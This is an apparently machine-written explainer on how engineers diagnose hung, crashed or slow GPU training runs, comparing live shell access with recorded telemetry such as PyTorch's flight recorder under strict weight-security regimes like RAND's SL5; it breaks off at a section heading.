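# Diagnosing failed AI training runs with recorded data instead of live shell access

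## How a large training run fails, and what an engineer does on the machines

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, and a single run can last for months. Runs of this size fail often. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs for 54 days. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report on running a 504-GPU cluster, cites this figure. After each interruption somebody has to find the cause, because a job that restarts on the same faulty machine will probably fail again. Engineers have traditionally logged in to the machines to investigate. The alternative is to use telemetry, the measurements and logs that software on each machine sends out without anyone logging in.

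### How a job divides its work

A cluster consists of servers called nodes, each usually with eight GPUs. A training job runs as many cooperating processes, called ranks, normally one per GPU. Ranks compute separately but constantly have to combine their results through collectives, which are communication steps that every rank in a group must join. A typical collective is the all-reduce. In the summing version, as AMD's *Collective Operations* defines it, each of k ranks provides an array of N numbers, and every rank receives an array whose i-th entry is the sum of the i-th entries of all k arrays. On NVIDIA's GPUs, a library called NCCL carries out these operations. A set of ranks that run collectives together is a process group, and one rank usually belongs to several.

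The way a job splits its work determines which ranks belong together. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of every batch of training data. The copies then sum their gradients, which are the corrections to the model's weights computed from each part of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs, so those GPUs must combine partial results inside each layer. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth. One GPU holds the early layers and passes its output to the GPU holding the next layers, and gradients travel in the opposite direction. A parallel group is a set of ranks that share one of these splits, such as the stages of one pipeline.

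Engineers combine these methods, and the number of GPUs needed is the product of their sizes. An example in NVIDIA's *Parallelism Strategies Guide* uses 64 GPUs (4 × 4 × 2 × 2) for 4-way tensor parallelism, 4-way pipeline parallelism, 2-way data parallelism and a 2-way split of long text sequences.

Because every rank belongs to several groups, one stuck rank can stop all the others. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hang on 16 machines that held four copies of a model, each split across a pipeline of four machines. Machine 15, the last stage of its pipeline, got stuck in a collective. Machine 14 then blocked while trying to send data, and machines 12 and 13 blocked while waiting to receive data. The other twelve machines were healthy, but after finishing their share of the step they had to sum gradients across all four copies, and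 they waited there for the stuck pipeline.

A rank can also miss a collective without being broken. PyTorch's developers have seen one rank run out of training data slightly early and leave the training loop one iteration before the rest. *Flight Recorder*, a blog post from the developers of the PyTorch training framework, states that all ranks in a group must run matching collectives in the same order. NCCL does not check that they do. The CPU queues up work for the GPU and carries on, and a GPU that begins a collective with a partner missing waits. An archived NVIDIA guide warns that the wait is indefinite, and AMD lists crashes and corrupted data as other possible results. In practice, a PyTorch timer ends the wait by killing the job, after ten minutes by default.

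### Crashes, hangs, slowdowns and wrong numbers

A training run can fail at startup, crash, hang or slow down. A job that crashes exits, while one that hangs stops making progress without exiting or reporting an error, so its GPUs stay reserved but do no useful work. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies 428 failures that users of one cloud company's platform reported between May 2023 and April 2024. Crashes during training made up 57.5%, failures at startup 21.3%, and hangs and slowdowns together 16.6%.

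In a slowdown, the job keeps running but each step takes longer than it should. Ranks synchronise at every step, so the slowest one sets the pace for all of them. Engineers call a slow rank or node a straggler. They often track speed as utilisation, the share of the GPUs' theoretical arithmetic capacity that the job uses. Lablup's operators repeatedly took two nodes out of use because training on them had become slow. They had noticed the slowdown only by comparing the speed of different sessions, because nothing on the cluster measured the time per step.

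Wrong numbers are the least visible of the four. The job runs at full speed but computes something incorrect because of a bug, bad data, or hardware that returns a wrong result without reporting an error (silent data corruption). The loss, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce, may jump or turn into NaN ("not a number", the value a computer stores when a calculation has no valid result), or there may be no sign at all. Collectives make this worse because they add a corrupted gradient into a sum that goes to every copy of the model, and the sum doesn't show which node was at fault. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) collects two published estimates of how often silent data corruption happens, both of which count only the cases somebody noticed. Meta attributed six of its interruptions in those 54 days to it, and Google put the rate in training its Gemini models at one event every week or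 two.

For diagnosis, a great deal depends on whether the failure leaves a message. Wan and colleagues call a failure explicit when it comes with a clear indicator such as an error message or a specific exit code, and implicit when it does not. Hangs, slowdowns and wrong numbers are mostly implicit. Over three months they counted incidents across 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform:

| Category | Symptom | Incidents | Share |
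|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | CUDA error (a failure in NVIDIA's GPU software layer) | 19,968 | 36.1% |
| Explicit | CPU overload | 6,095 | 11.0% |
| Explicit | CPU out of memory | 5,567 | 10.1% |
| Explicit | Ten other symptoms, such as full disks and network errors | 8,057 | 14.6% |
| Implicit | Hang | 5,506 | 9.9% |
| Implicit | Decline in utilisation | 442 | 0.8% |
| Implicit | NaN value | 148 | 0.3% |
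| Manual restart | Change to code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

In more than a sixth of these incidents, engineers stopped the job on purpose to change the code or the data. These restarts complicate diagnosis, because when a job fails just after a change, either the new code or the machines could be the cause.

Implicit failures are 11% of incidents, but they can take much longer to diagnose than explicit ones. ByteDance's engineers typically noticed an explicit failure within about a minute and located it in 2 to 15 minutes. One hang took them more than an hour and a half of manual work, and one case of silent data corruption took over eight hours of stress tests. Gu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-D*, found the same pattern on a 1,000-GPU cluster, where hangs and slow communication accounted for 35.2% of 91 interruptions but 70 hours, or 58.8%, of the time spent on diagnosis. That averages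 a little over two hours per case, compared with about 50 minutes for the other interruptions.

The tiny share for slowdowns may be too low. *FLARE* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 135 slowdowns and 127 errors across 3,047 jobs at Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company. Of the slowdowns, 78 were persistent and came from changes to software or settings. A monitor that looks for declines will miss a job that is slow from its first step, which may explain part of the gap between the two companies.

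An explicit failure can also be hard to explain. Wan and colleagues point out that a broken memory chip and badly written GPU code can produce the same illegal-memory-access error message. *Plumbline* (2026) adds that many crashes show up only as generic communication errors.

### What an engineer does with a shell

Suppose a job on 40 nodes has stopped printing progress. An engineer with live shell access, who can log in to a running node and type commands, has a fairly standard set of steps to try. Some only read the state of the job or the machine, and others change it. This difference matters because software can take readings automatically and send them out, but it can't record the result of a change until someone tries it.

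Most engineers begin with the logs. The operating system's kernel logs hardware events, and NVIDIA's driver adds numbered fault codes called XIDs to the same log. According to Lablup, XID 79 means that a GPU has lost its connection to the server and the node needs a reboot, while XID 94 means that the hardware has contained a memory error and restarting the process is enough. Faults in network cards and optical cables produce no XID, so a machine can be faulty even if its log shows none. Engineers only read data at this step, and they hardly need a shell to do it. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 89.9% of failures required detailed manual work on logs, which users had uploaded with their failure reports. A shell doesn't help when a node fails completely, because nobody can log in to it.

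The engineer can also query NCCL's built-in status service, RAS, to see how far each rank has got. NVIDIA's *RAS* documentation shows a sample reply in which 26 ranks have launched collective number 6,650 and six have only reached 6,649. This gap is harmless unless the counts have not gone up by the next query, which is a sign of a hang. Status queries don't change the job, and by default the service accepts them only from the same machine. Newer versions also accept control commands that modify the running job, but the only one so far switches detailed profiling on and off. NVIDIA expects users to follow up the status reply with log analysis and interactive debugging.

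The engineer next collects stack traces. A stack trace lists the functions that a process is executing at one moment, and the innermost call shows where it is stuck. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) explains how to use a tool called py-spy to get one from every process on 40 nodes with a single command. As *Mycroft* (2025) notes, py-spy does this without modifying the program's code, so it only reads from the job. It may still require a change to the node, because Linux often restricts which processes may inspect others. Bekman and Foreman's guide suggests either running py-spy with administrator rights or switching the restriction off, with a warning about the security implications.

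Stack traces work well when one rank is at a different point in the code from the rest. If rank 0 is in a data-loading function and all the others are in an all-reduce, rank 0 is the source of the problem. Cui and colleagues describe how this method fails when the fault is in the communication itself, because every rank is in the same all-reduce and the traces are identical. Loops cause a similar problem, because two ranks can be on the same line of code in different iterations.

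At that point an engineer may attach a debugger, a program that halts a process and inspects its memory. NVIDIA's *Process Hang* troubleshooting page recommends one called GDB for inspecting the non-Python parts of a stuck process. When the traces are identical, Cui and colleagues use a version that can also inspect the GPU. In a common form of all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring and pass chunks of data to their neighbours step by step, and each GPU keeps the current step number in a register. The transfer stopped at the connection with the lowest step number. In a test on 16 GPUs with one deliberately suspended, finding that connection took between 29 and 309 seconds, and a background program attached the debugger and read the registers by script. The debugger only reads when used this way, but the permission that lets it read a process's memory also lets the person using it change that memory.

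The more common way to find a bad connection is a bandwidth test, in which GPUs exchange data and the engineer looks for a pair that is slow or silent. The test needs the GPUs, so the engineer must first kill the hung job, which erases any evidence in its memory. The test also has to cover every communication group that the job had set up, which in Cui and colleagues' experience can take over half an hour at the thousand-GPU scale. An older variant repeatedly halves the set of suspect machines until one is left. Gu and colleagues object that such tests find only network and hardware faults, and cannot reproduce a logic error in the code or an intermittent fault. Software can start the same test without a person at a keyboard, but it is still an experiment, and telemetry from the failed job cannot replace it.

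As a last resort, an engineer edits the code and runs the job again. Bekman and Foreman recommend adding print statements labelled by rank before the suspect call, making NCCL logging more verbose, and running on only some of the GPUs to see which ones fail. PyTorch's developers write that without good records a communication timeout can take hours or longer to debug, often through reruns with extra debugging settings turned on. *Plumbline* describes developers resubmitting modified jobs by trial and error when they cannot reproduce a failure on a local machine. A rerun is a new job, perhaps on different nodes, so an intermittent fault may not come back. A shell makes the cycle quicker, although an engineer could in principle submit each new version through the ordinary job queue.

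All this access exposes the model's weights, which sit in GPU memory during training. ByteDance also keeps checkpoints, which are saved copies of the training state, in the nodes' main memory and on their local disks. A person who can log in with enough rights to debug the training process can generally copy the weights as well. The question is how much of the shell work operators can replace with readings recorded in advance and tests run by software before failures start to go unexplained.

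## The view that nobody should log in to the machines

Some security specialists would take live shell access away from everyone, including engineers, once a model is dangerous enough for a foreign state to want it. RAND (2024) argues in a report on protecting model weights that a thief who has them can run the model without restrictions or monitoring. Running it costs a tiny fraction of what training did. Employees could misuse a shell, and so could outsiders who steal an employee's credentials or take over their laptop. RAND therefore expects limits on insiders to stop many outsiders as well.

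### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including staff of AI companies and government security personnel. It sorted protective measures into five cumulative levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. Security Level 3 (SL3) is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, SL4 most standard operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND leaves others to decide which level a given model needs.

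| Level | Who can reach the weights, and how | Limit on data going out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees; the system logs each access | None given |
| SL2 | The whole development team, from the internal network, with hardware security keys | None given |
| SL3 | Authorised users, through interfaces that make copying difficult. At most 100 people may run arbitrary code under an output limit, and at most 50 may work freely on an isolated network | For arbitrary code, for example 1% of the weights' size per year |
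| SL4 | As SL3, on physically separate machines. Where the hardware allows it, only audited and signed code can decrypt the weights | For all connections together, for example 5% of the weights' size per year, enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | People working in person and under supervision on a completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | 50 GB per month from the isolated network |

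Debugging changes most at SL3. Up to SL2, an engineer on the team can log in to a node that has the weights in memory, provided the system records the login. From SL3 on, even authorised users may not read the weights directly. RAND notes that popular debugging software breaks this rule because it gives full access to the weights. A shell with administrator rights on a training node would break it for the same reason.

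At SL3, RAND still lets engineers run any code they like, either on a machine with capped output or in a closed room where the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry storage devices in or out. At SL5, people can still work at the machines, but never alone. Security takes priority at that level even when the system is down. For example, engineers may not plug an external device into the isolated network to debug a critical production problem.

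The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They also disagreed about output limits. Supporters thought a cap could prevent theft without getting in the way of legitimate work, while opponents thought it would severely harm that work and fail to prevent theft.

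### Weight Enclaves

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and they restrict interactive access more than RAND did. They wrote the draft, version 0.1, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their main use case is a company close to automating its own AI research, so they are not proposing these rules for every training run.

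In their design, the network for developing and running protected models has no connection to the outside world. Any system that needs direct access to the weights sits in a Weight Enclave, a further isolated part of that network inside a single building. The enclave handles training, fine-tuning, research on the model's internals, and inference (running the finished model).

An enclave runs only software on an approved list. Each program has to pass testing and then receive a cryptographic signature, so machines can check that nobody has altered it. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding environments in enclaves. They don't mention shells, but the ban almost certainly covers them, because a shell lets a person run commands that nobody has tested or signed. Elsewhere on the network they allow unreviewed code in confined environments. An engineer could perhaps use a shell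 there to reproduce a software bug on a less sensitive model, but that test would not reveal a faulty GPU inside the enclave.

The GPUs also have to check signatures, and they must stop the server's main processor from reading memory that holds sensitive data, even when an administrator makes the request. This would probably disable the kind of debugger that Cui and colleagues used to read GPU registers and find a broken connection. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an attacker could extract the weights by combining individually harmless operations. As one remedy, they suggest firmware that accepts operations only in an approved order. A bandwidth test on such a GPU would also need approval.

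Finally, hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that copying the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the theft. The limit only works if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a limit, but RAND gives a figure of 50 GB per month. Spread over the 16,384 GPUs of Meta's Llama 3 run, that is little more than one byte per GPU per second. If operators saved the whole allowance for failures, and the run failed as often as Meta's did, each failure could use about 215 MB, or 13 KB per GPU. That is probably enough for a compressed stack trace from every rank, but far too little for a detailed record of the preceding hour. RAND's SL4 example limits transfers to 5% of the model's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 GB per year, which is twelve times tighter.

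Such a cap protects weights because they are large. It does much less to protect research secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes these as harder to contain because a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Diagnostic output could include such secrets, so someone would also have to check what it contains.

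### What the enclave rules leave for diagnosis

Under these rules, an engineer can use only the recorders and tests that somebody built, signed and installed beforehand. A recorder also has to be running before the failure, because nobody can log in afterwards to switch on more detailed logging.

Signed programs could do much of the routine work that engineers do through a shell. One could watch for a stalled job, collect the kernel logs, query NCCL's status service and take a stack trace from every rank. Another could run a bandwidth test after the job has stopped. The analysis would have to happen inside the enclave, where the volume of data is not limited, and only the conclusion would need to leave. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this approach for outputs in general, by aggregating results or extracting only the necessary information. Their cap applies only to outgoing data, so the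 analysis software can be any size.

Debugging without a shell becomes difficult when engineers need information that nobody thought to record. With a shell, an engineer can add a print statement and try again within minutes, while in an enclave the changed code must first be tested and signed. RAND's SL4 requires at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code through which people and programs reach the weights. If a company applied the same delay to debugging changes, a run that failed every three hours would fail about eight more times before a new print statement took effect. The company could shorten the delay by automating the tests and signatures, but quick automatic approval is easier for an attacker to exploit.

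The March 2026 draft contains the strictest published rules on access to training machines, but it does not address any of this. It has no section on maintenance or audit logs, no rules on debugging or on telemetry from training jobs, and no plan for repairing a training run. Its logging requirements concern security, such as tamper-evident records of which software a chip is running. Its section on boundary protection covers the outbound limit but reserves none of it for diagnostics. The open questions in its appendix include the size of the limit but not how operators would investigate a failed run. These omissions are partly because Thiergart and colleagues deliberately began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A later version may fill the gap, since they built the draft on a US government catalogue of security controls that includes families of controls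 for auditing and maintenance.

### What AI companies say about their own clusters

According to OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from several people and expires after a set time. The research environment blocks outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations. In RAND's scheme, expiring permissions and approval by several people are SL3 measures. OpenAI also wants researchers to have enough access to the computing infrastructure to be productive, although the post doesn't mention shells. The company allows exceptions to its rules if other safeguards compensate for them.

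OpenAI tightened these controls in 2026, after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, better collection of security logs and fewer standing privileges (permissions an account holds all the time). The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, and reported great cost and delays to its research. This is decent evidence that an AI company will slow its own work for security. However, most of the new measures are meant to contain the models, and OpenAI again does not say whether an engineer can open a shell on a training node.

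Neither post states that OpenAI trains without live shell access. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, for their contributions, but give no example of a company that already trains this way. They acknowledge that some of their requirements depart significantly from current practice.

### Apple's servers without a shell

The best-documented precedent is an inference system, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed it to keep users' data private even from its own staff. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system's security, requires that the system have no privileged interfaces that would let reliability engineers get around the privacy protections.

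In a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple explains that its Private Cloud Compute nodes have no remote or local shell, none of the tools needed for debugging, and no general-purpose logging system. The only records that can leave a node are "pre-specified, structured, and audited logs and metrics". According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a dedicated program filters the logs on their way out, and Apple released the program's source code along with other parts of the system. Apple accepted these conditions for a commercial service, and a training job in a Weight Enclave would face similar ones.

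Apple had an easier problem, though, partly because the software on its nodes stays the same between releases. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promises to publish the software image of every production build, and users' devices send data only to nodes that can prove they are running a published image. A training job's code may change from week to week, and each change would need a new round of testing and signing.

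Inference code is also easier to audit because its job is simpler. It reads the weights, computes an answer and returns it. RAND's SL4 rules for protected hardware assume this kind of code, since they allow approved code to output only the model's response. The security company Irregular published a whitepaper with Anthropic on similar protections, also designed for inference. Training code changes the weights at every step, exchanges gradients among thousands of GPUs and saves complete copies of the model, so auditors must distinguish theft from many more legitimate movements of sensitive data.

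Failures also have different consequences in training and inference. When a node fails during inference, its requests are lost or have to be repeated, but the rest of the service can keep running, and operators can often restart the node without finding the cause. In training, one stuck rank can stop thousands of GPUs, and the evidence may be spread across all of them. RAND considered whether sealed devices could handle training and left several questions open, including how to synchronise weights between GPUs. It expects companies to train on a completely isolated network instead, where engineers could still work at the machines under supervision.

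## The view that records made in advance are enough

Engineers at Meta and in the PyTorch project have already built much of what a cluster without shells would need, although they wanted to diagnose hangs faster, not to protect weights. They record every collective with little overhead while the job runs, write the records to storage when it fails, and analyse them afterwards. Phillip Liu, Uttam Thakore, Junjie Wang and Justin Yang argue for this method in the *Flight Recorder* blog post, which PyTorch published on 25 March 2026. They don't propose removing shell access, but if the records are as useful for diagnosing hangs as they believe, engineers would rarely have to log in to investigate one.

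The flight recorder, PyTorch's in-memory log of each rank's recent collectives, is older than the post. Meta mentioned it in its 2024 paper on Llama 3. A reader of that paper asked in the forum thread *PyTorch NCCL Flight Recorder* where to find it, and the developers answered that they would release it as a prototype in PyTorch 2.5.

### How PyTorch detects a hang

By default, PyTorch kills a hung job after ten minutes. The timer is part of a watchdog, a thread that runs alongside the training code in every rank. PyTorch puts a marker called a CUDA event into the GPU's queue before and after each collective, and the watchdog regularly checks whether the GPU has passed the second marker. If the GPU takes longer than the time limit, the watchdog raises an error and stops the job. Users call this an NCCL watchdog timeout, although the error comes from PyTorch.

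PyTorch's developers keep the error message short because a watchdog that collected more information could get stuck itself. The message gives the type, size and sequence number of the collective that timed out, plus a stack trace. But the trace is from the watchdog's own thread, so it doesn't show which line of the training code called the collective.

The rank that reports the timeout is also rarely the one that caused it. Suppose rank 5 gets stuck loading data and never issues the next all-reduce. Its watchdog has no unfinished collective to time, so it raises no error. The other ranks have issued the all-reduce and are waiting for rank 5, and the first to reach the time limit reports the failure. An engineer who logged in to the node named in the error message would find a healthy machine.

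Nor is the collective in the message always the cause, because the ranks may have fallen out of step earlier. Liu and his co-authors define formally what it takes to stay in step. For a process group G, let C(p, i) be the i-th collective that rank p executes in G. Then the following must hold:

C(p, i) = C(q, i) for every i and for any two ranks p and q in G.

A group that breaks this rule is desynchronised, meaning its ranks have issued different collectives or some have issued none. Collectives are matched only by their position in the sequence. In an example from PyTorch's older tutorial on the recorder, two ranks each sum an array of 12 numbers four times, but rank 0 also sums an array of 20 numbers after the second. Rank 0's third collective therefore has 20 numbers while rank 1's has 12, and the job times out.

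A job can also hang even when each group follows the rule on its own. Suppose GPUs A and B both belong to two groups, and the program queues one collective from each group back to back. If A starts with one group's collective and B with the other's, each waits forever for the other. Meta has seen this occasionally. NCCL 2.26 added a setting that makes GPUs run collectives in the order the CPU queued them.

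Almost all of Meta's watchdog timeouts came from desynchronisation, and very few from a collective that was just slow. The engineers conclude that raising the time limit won't fix the problem. This seems a little too strong, since one cause they list is a rank taking over ten minutes longer than the others to compile its code, and a longer limit would presumably help in that case.

### What the recorder stores

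Each rank keeps its own record in the server's main memory, in a ring buffer. This is a list of fixed length in which new entries overwrite the oldest ones. A single buffer covers all the groups to which the rank belongs. For every collective, the recorder stores:

- its type, such as all-reduce, and its process group
- a sequence number, which counts up separately within each group
- the size and data type of its input and output
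- the call stack, a stack trace from the moment when the program called it
- its state

A collective is scheduled once the CPU has put it into the GPU's queue, started once the GPU begins to execute it, and completed once the GPU finishes. If a rank has no entry for a collective that the other ranks in its group issued, the analysis treats the collective as not scheduled, or missing, on that rank.

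The "started" state is less dependable than the others. Recording start markers is optional in PyTorch's list of settings, and the older tutorial says it may use some CPU time. The start-time field is empty in a sample record from that tutorial. Without start markers, the recorder probably cannot distinguish a queued collective from a running one.

PyTorch recommends a buffer of 2,000 entries, and how much time that covers depends on the job. One user's two-machine job, described at the end of this section, ran about 1.16 million collectives in roughly one and a half to three days. At that rate, 2,000 entries cover about four to seven minutes, and a large job with several parallel groups may well fill the buffer faster. This is usually enough for a hang, because a stuck rank stops adding entries, so the buffer still holds its last few minutes of activity. It would not help with a problem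 that began an hour earlier.

Meta leaves the recorder on for every job in most of its training systems. Its engineers describe the overhead as minor but give no figure. Overhead had been a problem with an older PyTorch tool, desync-debug, which compared ranks while the job was still running and slowed down large jobs. Another option, still in PyTorch's documentation, checks before every collective that all ranks have arrived and that their data have matching shapes. This catches a mismatch before it causes a hang, but PyTorch recommends it only for debugging because it can slow the program. In practice, using it means rerunning the failed job, which the recorder is meant to avoid.

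### Getting a record out of every rank

A record from one rank is of little use alone because the analysis compares ranks. The rank that matters most is also the most likely to be stuck. In earlier versions, a rank's watchdog could hang as well as its GPU, and the rank then wrote no record.

PyTorch now sends the signal to write the buffers through a TCPStore, a small database that the ranks share and reach over ordinary network connections instead of through NCCL. When a watchdog detects a timeout, it puts the signal in this store. On each rank, a separate monitor thread checks the store once a second by default and writes the rank's buffer to a file when it finds the signal. The monitor thread can do this even if the training code, the GPU and the watchdog are all stuck. In a log from the forum thread *Watchdog caught collective operation timeout*, rank 15 received the signal through the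 store after a timeout on rank 6.

A rank in several groups has a watchdog and a monitor thread for each group, and these threads could interfere with each other. PyTorch therefore uses the monitor of the default group, which contains every rank, to write the file. The other monitors sleep briefly, for example for a minute, so that they don't shut down the process before the file is complete.

The files go to the node's local disk unless the operator chooses another destination. At Meta, software outside the job collects them from all ranks after the job ends, so nobody has to log in to fetch them. PyTorch's developers report that with this design, nearly 100% of timeouts at Meta yield a record from every rank. That is good evidence that the collection works, but they give no figure for how often the records lead to the right cause.

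### Comparing the records

PyTorch includes an analysis program called fr_trace. It lines up the records from all ranks by process group and sequence number, so that each row should correspond to one collective. It then looks for rows where the ranks' records differ and lists the ranks that took part, the details of the collective, and the call stack from one of those ranks.

The developers chose to run this analysis after the job ends because a job that has timed out is already failing. If even one rank died while the ranks were comparing their records, the comparison would fail, and keeping thousands of GPUs waiting for the result would be expensive.

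The type of disagreement narrows down the cause:

| What the records show | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| A rank never issued the collective | Its CPU was stuck or slow, its code took a different path, or its GPU had already hung |
| Ranks issued different types of collective, or called them from different places in the code | The code took different paths on different ranks |
| Ranks issued the same collective with different sizes or data types | The program passed wrong arguments |
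| Ranks issued the same collective but reached different states | A CPU delay, a GPU hang, a hardware fault or a network fault |
| All ranks started the collective and none finished | A network fault |

The rows for a missing rank and for different states are the ambiguous ones. A GPU hang can produce either, depending on whether the CPU stopped to wait for the GPU before or after it queued the collective. The recorder is therefore better at finding the rank where the failure occurred than at explaining why it occurred.

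Meta's engineers have added a grid display of the records, with one row for each combination of rank and group and one column for each position in the sequence. Collectives of the same type from the same place in the code have the same colour, so a rank that has taken a different path stands out. Selecting cells shows their call stacks for comparison. The engineers find the display especially useful when one rank belongs to many groups. They have published a version built from open-source parts.

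The raw records would probably be too large for the strictest limits on outgoing data. The sample entry in PyTorch's older tutorial is roughly a kilobyte of text. At that size, a full buffer would be about 2 MB, and the buffers of 16,384 ranks would total about 33 GB. That is about 150 times the 215 MB per failure that RAND's SL5 example would allow on a run like Llama 3. The records are repetitive and would compress well, but perhaps not by a factor of 150. The fr_trace report on a single mismatch, however, is about ten lines long.

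### Stack traces without a login

The recorder's last entry for a stuck rank shows the last collective it called, but the rank may have got stuck anywhere in the code after that. The March post acknowledged this gap and said that, to diagnose a timeout properly, engineers also need to know what each CPU was doing at the time, for example loading data, waiting for the GPU or handling an error. The authors recommended collecting stack traces from all ranks with a tool such as py-spy, and noted that PyTorch had no tool of its own for displaying them together.

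PyTorch's debug server fills much of this gap. Tristan Rice of Meta presented it at PyTorch Conference Europe on 8 April 2026. Every rank runs a small worker server, and a front end on rank 0 queries them all and combines the responses. The announcement *Distributed Debug Server* lists Python stack traces, py-spy traces that also cover C++ code, flight recorder analysis, on-demand performance profiles and tools for inspecting the TCPStore. Its developers have tested the server on 100,000 ranks with simple requests, but expect it to be much slower when the responses are large.

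On a cluster without shell access, the server's most useful function is saving stack traces and recorder data automatically. Once the operator has chosen a directory, the server writes the data there every 60 seconds by default, so nobody has to send a request during a hang. If a rank doesn't respond within a time limit, also 60 seconds by default, the server lists it as unavailable. PyTorch describes the server as experimental and recommends it only for trusted networks.

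A newer version of the recorder is part of TorchComms, an optional communication library that sits on top of NCCL and similar libraries. The recorder attaches to the library's collectives from outside, so users don't need to change their training code, and PyTorch turns it on automatically for jobs that use TorchComms. It also works with Gloo, a library for communication between CPUs. The March post had listed both TorchComms and Gloo as future work. TorchComms is also still experimental.

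PyTorch's *Debugging Hangs with Flight Recorder Using TorchComms and Debug Server*, a 2026 tutorial, shows how these parts work together in a job with two ranks. Both ranks complete three all-reduces and one broadcast, a collective that copies data from one rank to all the others. PyTorch numbers these collectives from 0 to 3. Rank 1 then sleeps indefinitely, while rank 0 issues another all-reduce, number 4, and waits for it to finish. The debug server writes its files every three seconds, and rank 0 times out after 15 seconds.

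The server's table of collectives shows rank 1 missing from number 4. The raw records show the same thing, with five entries for rank 0 and four for rank 1. An engineer could tell from these alone that rank 1 had stopped somewhere after the broadcast. The stack traces show that rank 0 is at line 148 of the program, in the all-reduce, and rank 1 is at line 140, in the sleep command.

The sample output marks every collective as scheduled, including the four that finished. This run used CPUs and Gloo, and its diagnosis relied on the missing entry and the stack trace because the states were no help. The hang was also about the easiest one to diagnose that could be constructed, with two ranks, one group and a fault that stays on the same line of code. A real job has thousands of ranks in overlapping groups, and several ranks may be missing from different collectives at once.

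### What Meta found

Liu and co-authors break down the causes of watchdog timeouts in four of Meta's training systems, three for recommendation models and one for language models. In each system, more than 60% of timeouts began on the CPU, with no fault in the GPU, the network or other hardware. Network and hardware problems accounted for 20 to 30%. The other two categories, GPU programs that hang and collectives with wrong arguments, together made up less than 20%.

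Some of the CPU problems are simple delays, where one rank may spend too long loading data, saving a checkpoint or compiling. PyTorch's compiler translates model code into faster GPU code while the job runs, and the time it needs depends on the data. A rank that finds the compiled code in its cache may be ready long before one that has to compile from scratch. Timeouts caused by these differences led PyTorch's developers to add collectives that coordinate compilation between ranks.

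In other cases the ranks take different paths through the code. The compiler can cause this itself when differences in the data lead it to generate code with different collectives on different ranks. Meta's engineers found that this is one of the more common causes of divergence in jobs that use the compiler.

Error handling is a less obvious cause of timeouts. Normally a rank that hits a fatal error exits, and PyTorch stops the others. But the code that handles the error may start a collective, try to shut down the process group, or ignore the error. The failed rank and the healthy ones then wait for each other, and ten minutes later a healthy rank reports a timeout, even though the original error may have had nothing to do with communication.

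These figures support the case for recording in advance, because live shell access gives an engineer little advantage in finding a logic fault if the call stacks are already on disk. But the engineers publish percentages without the number of timeouts behind them, and three of the four systems train recommendation models, which differ substantially from language models. The figures also cover only jobs that timed out. A job that runs slowly or computes wrong numbers still completes its collectives, so it never triggers the recorder.

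The post includes two cases, both from recommendation systems. In one, the ranks were supposed to combine their measurements of the model's performance through a collective and log the result. Some ranks skipped this step and went on to the next collective, while the rest waited for them. The last column of Meta's grid showed the ranks that were combining measurements in one colour and those that had moved on in another. The engineers compared the call stacks and found a faulty condition in the training code that made a rank skip the measurements if its data met certain criteria.

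The other, harder case involved all_to_all, a collective in which every rank sends different data to every other rank. Recommendation models use it heavily because they spread huge lookup tables over many GPUs. The job had stopped with some GPUs in a version of all_to_all that divides the data evenly and others in a version that doesn't. The engineers first tried to find out why the ranks had chosen different versions, but made no progress.

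The call stacks then showed that the two versions belonged to consecutive steps of the program, which every rank had called in the same order. But the input sizes for the earlier collective were wrong, so some ranks finished it and moved on while others were still waiting for data, which made the later collective look wrong.

Neither account mentions anyone logging in to a node. The all_to_all case shows, however, that interpreting even good records takes expertise. The engineers had the data they needed from the start and still followed a wrong lead. Such expertise is scarce, even at Meta. According to the programme of @Scale's *Systems & Reliability 2026* (2026), a conference for engineers of large systems, non-experts may never find the cause of a timeout.

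Meta has turned its experience into a decision tree and written instructions, and is now handing part of the work to AI. *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts* (Liu, Wu and Thakore, 2026) describes an AI agent that follows a structured procedure with a little human direction. The conference programme mentions strong early results but no success rate. The work suits an agent because the evidence is in files it can read without access to the running job.

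### Faults that the records do not settle

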